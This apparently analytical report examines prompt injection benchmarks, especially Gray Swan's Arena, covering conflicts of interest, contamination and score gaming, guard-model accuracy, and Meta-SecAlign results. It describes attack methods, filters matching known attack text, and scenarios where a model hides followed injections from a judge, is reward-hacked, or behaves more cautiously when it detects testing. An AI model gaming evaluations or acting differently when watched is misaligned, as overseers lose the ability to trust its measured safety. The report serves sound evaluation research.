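In their March 2026 paper, Dziemian and colleagues said they would try to update the benchmark every quarter through new competitions, each with new scenarios and the latest models. Gray Swan has kept running competitions, and the tracker lists 19 between September 2024 and November 2026, an average of one every six weeks. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that a new version of the Arena offered $300,000 in prizes for attacks on AI agents.

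The November competition tested 24 models. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so people attacking live models could still find weaknesses in the most robust one.

Gray Swan has evidently renewed the prompt injection benchmark itself, but it is less clear that it has added new attacks every quarter, as scheduled. Two later versions are known, the smaller set from July and version 2.0 from the end of the year, whereas quarterly updates would have produced about three by December. The July version may also have been a selection of attacks from the original competition rather than new ones.

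Renewing the attacks also means that old and new scores can't be compared directly. The 2.5% for Opus 4.5 is its failure rate on all the stored attacks, with one attempt each, while the 2.0% for Opus 5 is the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts on a different set. To measure progress, Gray Swan would have to run older models on each new version, as was proposed for Dynabench.

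### Gray Swan's partners and customers

Several of the companies with models in the second competition also helped shape it. Anthropic proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design and the paper. Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute advised on the scenarios and scoring. Gray Swan ran the competition, built the benchmark and wrote the paper.

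Claude models ranked first at the time, but there is fairly good evidence against a simple bias towards Gray Swan's partners. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and the researchers found no clear link between a model's ASR and the number of people who attacked it. Two Google models now lead the tracker, although Google had no authors on the paper. A developer that knows what kinds of scenario to expect could still have a smaller advantage.

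Gray Swan also has financial ties to the companies it tests. When it raised $40 million in May 2026, it named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its services, said it had over 20 customers, and counted 11 recent system cards that cited its work (Gray Swan, 2026). *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, by Gray Swan, offers model developers findings to cite in their reports and attacks to use in further training.

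The company also sells software that protects AI agents while they run. It could gain from good results, which please the developers that pay for its tests, or from bad ones, which might persuade other businesses to buy protection. According to UA.News, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia and still published the 94.3% figure for Nvidia's model.

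An entry dated 2 December 2026 in the tracker's list of changes may point to a more direct conflict of interest. It announces prompt injection results for a version of the same Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which appears to be Gray Swan's own. If so, the company is scoring its own product on attacks that it selected and that outsiders can't see.

The two government institutes are in the best position to check Gray Swan's work because they receive all the data from the second competition. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own tests and to advise on future competitions. It has not said that it will audit the published scores.

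## Contamination and gaming: how scores rise without robustness

A developer that trains on the attacks Gray Swan shares with it can expect a better score even if its next model is just as easy to attack in new ways. This is contamination, and it can also happen by accident when developers collect benchmark files along with other text from the web. Gaming is deliberately improving the score, for instance by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. There is little direct evidence on either problem for robustness benchmarks, and much of it has more than one explanation.

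### What can leak

The harmful requests in a benchmark are usually public. A developer can train a model to refuse the 100 requests in JailbreakBench however an attacker words them. The score then improves even against an adaptive attacker who writes new jailbreaks for every model, because each jailbreak still has to get an answer to one of the same 100 requests.

If only the attack texts leak, a model or a filter can learn to recognise their wording. The attack success rate (ASR) on the stored attacks then falls towards zero, but a program that writes new attacks, such as AutoDojo, should still find the remaining weaknesses.

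Scenarios leak through papers and logs as well as through the benchmark's own files. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) print an AgentDojo example in which the agent's instructions name the user as Emma Johnson of Blue Sparrow Tech. Logs of their tests are also in AgentDojo's public code repository. A model trained on such pages could learn the right tool calls for each task, which would raise its utility. It could also learn that Emma Johnson's files tend to contain attacks.

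A developer who knows the judge's criteria can train a model so that the judge doesn't count some of its failures. In Gray Swan's second competition, most attacks counted only if the agent's reply didn't reveal them, and Dziemian and colleagues published examples of the scoring rules. Suppose a developer trained its model to mention every instruction it found in a document, including those it had followed. An agent that sent a confidential file to an attacker and then told the user about it would count as secure in 34 of the 41 scenarios. When a model learns this kind of exploit in training, researchers call it reward hacking, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes as a pervasive failure mode.

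### Why developers should still train on known attacks

Suppose a model fails on 20% of the attacks in a public collection and 20% of new ones. After its developer trains it on the collection, it resists all the public attacks but still fails on 18% of new ones. If half of real attackers copy public attacks, attackers' overall success rate drops from 20% to 9%. Users are much safer, so a developer who refused to train on the collection to keep the benchmark clean would be doing them a disservice.

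However, a tester who replays the public collection now measures an ASR of zero. That number is correct for attackers who copy from the collection, but it is no longer evidence about the 18%. The developer needs different attacks to measure that, and readers need to know which attacks were in the training data.

### Guard models on published and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten guard models, which classify a prompt as safe or unsafe before an LLM answers it. He tested them on 1,300 prompts from published collections, including JailbreakBench, and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports that every model did worse on the new prompts.

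Part of this drop comes from the mix of prompts. Accuracy includes harmless prompts that the guard should allow, and these made up about 500 of the 1,300 published prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A lenient guard that allows nearly everything will therefore score much higher on the published set.

Young's other figures allow a comparison of the harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It classified 49 of the new prompts correctly, and at most 10 of those were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts. The other 718 to 728 it caught were among the 800 published harmful prompts. The table gives the same calculation for five of the guards, in percent.

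| Guard model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, published | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

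Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop in accuracy disappears when only harmful prompts are counted, because it caught about a fifth of them in both sets. The three strongest guards show a real drop of somewhere between 31 and 62 points.

Contamination is one possible explanation, but the new prompts were also harder. A typical published prompt asks for a script that secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one new prompt, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. A guard could easily miss the vendor prompt without having memorised the published one, and some people would say the guard should allow the question. A guard that had learned to spot famous role-play jailbreaks in general would show a similar drop. Young accepts that his results can't prove contamination.

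He also placed the prompts inside seven sets of instructions to the guard. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, which he takes as a sign that it understands what makes a prompt harmful. But the test prompts stayed the same, so the accuracy of a guard that had memorised them would also have been stable.

### Meta's SecAlign on benchmarks and in the Arena

In SecAlign training, the developer adds an unrelated instruction to a piece of data, then trains the model to prefer answering the user's request over answering the added instruction. Chen and colleagues, from Meta and Berkeley, used an improved version to train Meta-SecAlign-70B from Llama 3.3 70B. They report the attack success rates (ASRs) below, in percent. WASP tests agents that browse the web, and SEP hides instructions in ordinary text.

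| Model | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | WASP | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 53.8 | 14.7 | 2.4 | 99.7 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1 | 27.9 | 14.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 74.6 |

A model's score on one benchmark may reveal little about its score on another. Among the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted nearly every attack on InjecAgent but failed on more than a quarter of those on AgentDojo. GPT-5 was almost perfect on all three agent benchmarks but failed on half of SEP. Its developer may have trained it on agent attacks, or it may be less likely to resist a hidden instruction that can do no damage. The results in the table fit both explanations, and Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison with commercial models is not like for like.

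Meta-SecAlign-70B did well on all four, but all these attacks are static. When the researchers used the model's gradients to write attacks for it, on a different set of tasks, the attack success rate was 47.1%, compared with 98.1% for the undefended model.

Meta also entered a 70B SecAlign model in Gray Swan's second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Its ASR there was at most 8.5%, the highest rate of any model. This can't be compared with the 1.9% on AgentDojo, because participants made many exploratory attempts and an attack had to stay hidden to count. A better comparison is with other models in the same competition. Dziemian and colleagues saved up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, so an easily attacked model averages close to nine.

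| Model | Successful attacks saved | Scenarios available | Average per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 | 41 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 41 | 6.7 |
| SecAlign 70B | 217 | 33 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 | 163 | 41 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 41 | 1.1 |

SecAlign can't read images, so it could not be tested on the eight computer-use scenarios. If it also missed the four pilot scenarios, its average would be 7.5 attacks per scenario. Participants must have broken it in at least 25 scenarios, since 24 scenarios at the cap of nine attacks each would give only 216. By this measure, the specially trained model did about as well as Qwen3 VL, one of the easier models to attack. This ranking is rough because the cap hides some differences between weak models.

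Contamination probably did not cause the difference. Chen and colleagues trained on general instructions with simple injections and say that the training data contained none of the test attacks. More likely, the benchmark attacks resemble those simple injections, while people in the Arena could read the conversation and keep adjusting their text. Other tests fit this explanation. SecAlign models also did much worse than they did on AgentDojo when tested against LLMail-Inject's stored emails, which people had written by trial and error, and against the attacker that Shilov and colleagues trained.

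The two tests may not have used exactly the same model, because Chen and colleagues revised their paper after the competition. A mistake in the set-up could also have weakened SecAlign in the Arena, though Meta advised Gray Swan on how to host the model. Chen and colleagues themselves say it is still vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

### Comparing an old set with a fresh one

The standard way to look for contamination is to test a system on the old set and on a fresh set of the same difficulty. Equal difficulty is hard to guarantee, so the tester also runs both sets on a control, a system that can't have seen the old set. If O and F are the ASRs on the old and fresh sets, s is the suspected system and c is the control, then

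estimated effect = (F_s − O_s) − (F_c − O_c).

Suppose the suspected system's ASR is 5% on the old set and 25% on the fresh one, a rise of 20 points. The control's ASR rises from 30% to 38%, so the fresh set seems to be about 8 points harder to defend against. The estimated effect is 20 − 8 = 12 points.

With 200 independent attacks in each set, the margin of error is

1.96 × √[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 200] = 0.114,

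or about ±11 points. The tester could barely rule out an effect of zero. A margin of ±5 points would take roughly 1,050 attacks in each set. Testing both systems on the same attacks may narrow the margin somewhat, but groups of near-identical attacks widen it.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The control has never seen the old set. A model whose weights were final before the set came out is a safe choice, which is another reason to keep old models.
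- The fresh set is harder by the same amount for both systems. This fails if, for example, the testers selected the fresh attacks on a model closely related to one of them.
- Percentage points mean the same thing for both systems. Suppose a robust system goes from 2% to 6% and a weak control from 40% to 67%. The formula gives −23 points, although the odds of a successful attack roughly tripled for both. Comparing odds is usually safer when the two systems start far apart.

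Even a clear positive result doesn't show how the old set affected the system. The developer may have trained on the attacks by accident, patched them deliberately or tuned a filter until the score looked good.

Benchmark builders can avoid most of these problems by collecting all the attacks at once, splitting them at random, and publishing only one half. The two halves then differ in difficulty only by chance, so any later gap between a system's scores on them is good evidence that the published half has affected the system. Lakera and Gray Swan both keep some attacks private, but they chose weak ones to publish, so their public and private sets differ in difficulty.

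Gray Swan could still run a version of the test with the attacks it has. Its benchmark contains 337 attacks found on Claude models and 272 found on GPT models, and Anthropic received only the Claude attacks. If a new Claude model resisted those unusually well compared with the GPT attacks, training on the shared attacks would be a likely reason. A Google model could serve as the control because Google received neither group. The main difficulty is that attacks tend to transfer well within a company's family of models, which would make the Claude attacks harder for a new Claude model to resist and could hide some of the effect of training on them.

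### Reporting the best of many variants

The best-known case of leaderboard gaming comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Some companies could test variants this way and publish only the results they liked.

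The same study estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open models together had received 29.7%. Training on such data raised scores on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Chatbot Arena measures people's preferences, not robustness, but selecting the best of many noisy results inflates any kind of score.

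Suppose a developer has n equally good variants, and each measured score has a random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of the n scores beats the true value by e_n × σ, where e_n depends only on n. The table assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The third column is for a rating with σ = 10 points. The last column is for a robustness test with 200 attacks and a true ASR of 10%, where σ = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 2.1 percentage points.

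| Variants tested | e_n | Average gain in rating | Average ASR of the best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 6.7% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 5.8% |

By testing 27 variants and reporting the best one, the developer can show an attack success rate of about 6% without having improved anything. The gain from picking the best score is smaller if all the variants face the same 200 attacks and mostly fail on the same ones. Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the best one usually brings some true improvement. Testing the chosen variant once more on new attacks removes the part of the gain that came from luck.

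This is even easier with a public robustness benchmark than with Chatbot Arena, because developers can run AgentDojo on their own computers as often as they like without anyone else knowing.

### Ways to game a robustness test

The simplest way for an agent to get a perfect robustness score is to do nothing, and developers can train it to do this by accident. The original SecAlign method always put the training injection at the end of the data. When Chen and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's request, so the agent returned an empty answer. Its attack success rate was zero, but it completed only 6.2% of the user tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. Putting about half of the injections at the beginning of the data largely fixed this.

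A utility score exposes an agent that does nothing, but it can miss a defence that drops part of the text. *SecFid* also measures fidelity, or how much of the legitimate content a model keeps. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity and 47.8% security. SecAlign raised security to 99.3% on two Llama models, with fidelity of 71.0% to 73.9%. Another defence, Defensive Tokens, reached about 98% security by suppressing more than half of the harmless content. In 252 tests with tools, security stayed between 94% and 100%, while fidelity ranged from 32% to 73%. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a research note on the same work, points out that most evaluations check only whether the injected instruction ran and whether the answer is still useful.

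A developer can also screen the model's inputs with a filter that matches known attack texts. Suppose the model alone fails on 40% of attacks, and the filter blocks 95% of the benchmark's attacks but only 10% of new ones. The measured attack success rate is then 2%, while the rate for new attacks is 36%. AgentDojo's "Important message" template is easy to filter this way because many researchers use it unchanged.

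Developers can also exploit the choice of how many attempts to report. A developer could publish only the low ASR after one attempt, or pick the number at which its own system leads. Publishing the ASR at several agreed numbers of attempts would prevent this with almost no extra work, since the tester already has the data.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave more cautiously. Fixed names such as Emma Johnson make the test easier to detect. A tester can change the names, dates and companies in a benchmark and run it again. If the attack success rate rises by more than chance would explain, the model was probably responding to the old details.

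In the Arena, attacks succeeded in 2.5% of attempts on coding scenarios and 4.8% of attempts on other scenarios with tools. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts and suggest that these scenarios may be more like the data used in safety training. The coding attacks may also have been harder to carry out, so the gap is weak evidence that similarity to training data lowers attack success.

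### Countermeasures and what they cost

Outsiders can't check scores on a hidden test set, such as b3's. Hiding the test set also protects it less than it seems to when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send every attack there. The developer could save the attacks unless a contract forbids it.

Gray Swan's data sharing further weakens its hidden set. Anthropic may receive 337 attacks on its own models and 957 on open ones, which together make up 48% of the benchmark, and OpenAI's share is 46%. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, says the held-out part keeps the benchmark sound, but separate scores for the shared and held-out attacks would make the results much easier to interpret.

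A canary string is a unique random code that benchmark builders put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the code, it has probably seen the files. Adding a canary string takes almost no effort, but it relies on developers to do the search. It also fails when someone copies an attack into a paper or forum post without the code. Canary strings therefore help mainly against accidental contamination.

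Renewing the attacks on a fixed schedule is more effective because a model can't have trained on attacks written after it was finished. If the organisers also publish the date of each attack, readers can see which models predate it. CAISI argues that security evaluations have to keep changing anyway, because real attackers keep looking for new methods. The main drawback is the price. The Arena's second competition offered $40,000 in prizes, or about $15 for each of the 2,679 attacks in the benchmark. Four such competitions a year would cost $160,000 in prizes, plus staff and computing.

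Paraphrasing the old attacks takes much less work, since an LLM can reword thousands in a day. Paraphrases defeat filters that match exact strings, but not a model that has learned the technique behind the attacks. Rewording can also weaken an attack, as the b3 researchers found when an LLM adapted their attacks, so a lower ASR on the paraphrases may reflect worse attacks. A higher ASR is fairly good evidence that the system had learned the original wording. Testers can run the paraphrases on an older model as a control.

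Limits on submissions reduce the gain from testing many variants. In the example above, a limit of two would cut the average gain from 2.0 standard deviations to 0.56. But honest developers would get less feedback, and a company could evade the limit by submitting through partners. Organisers can enforce a limit only if the test set is hidden. Requiring developers to publish every result, including those for models they never release, would do more than a limit to reveal selection.

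Independent testing stops developers from choosing the judge, the number of attempts or the best of several runs. Croce and Hein's tests of image classifiers suggest how much this can matter. They nearly always gave worse results than the developers had reported, although much of the difference came from stronger attacks. Funding such tests can create conflicts of interest like Gray Swan's. If a model was trained on public attacks, an independent tester who replays them will get the same inflated score as the developer.
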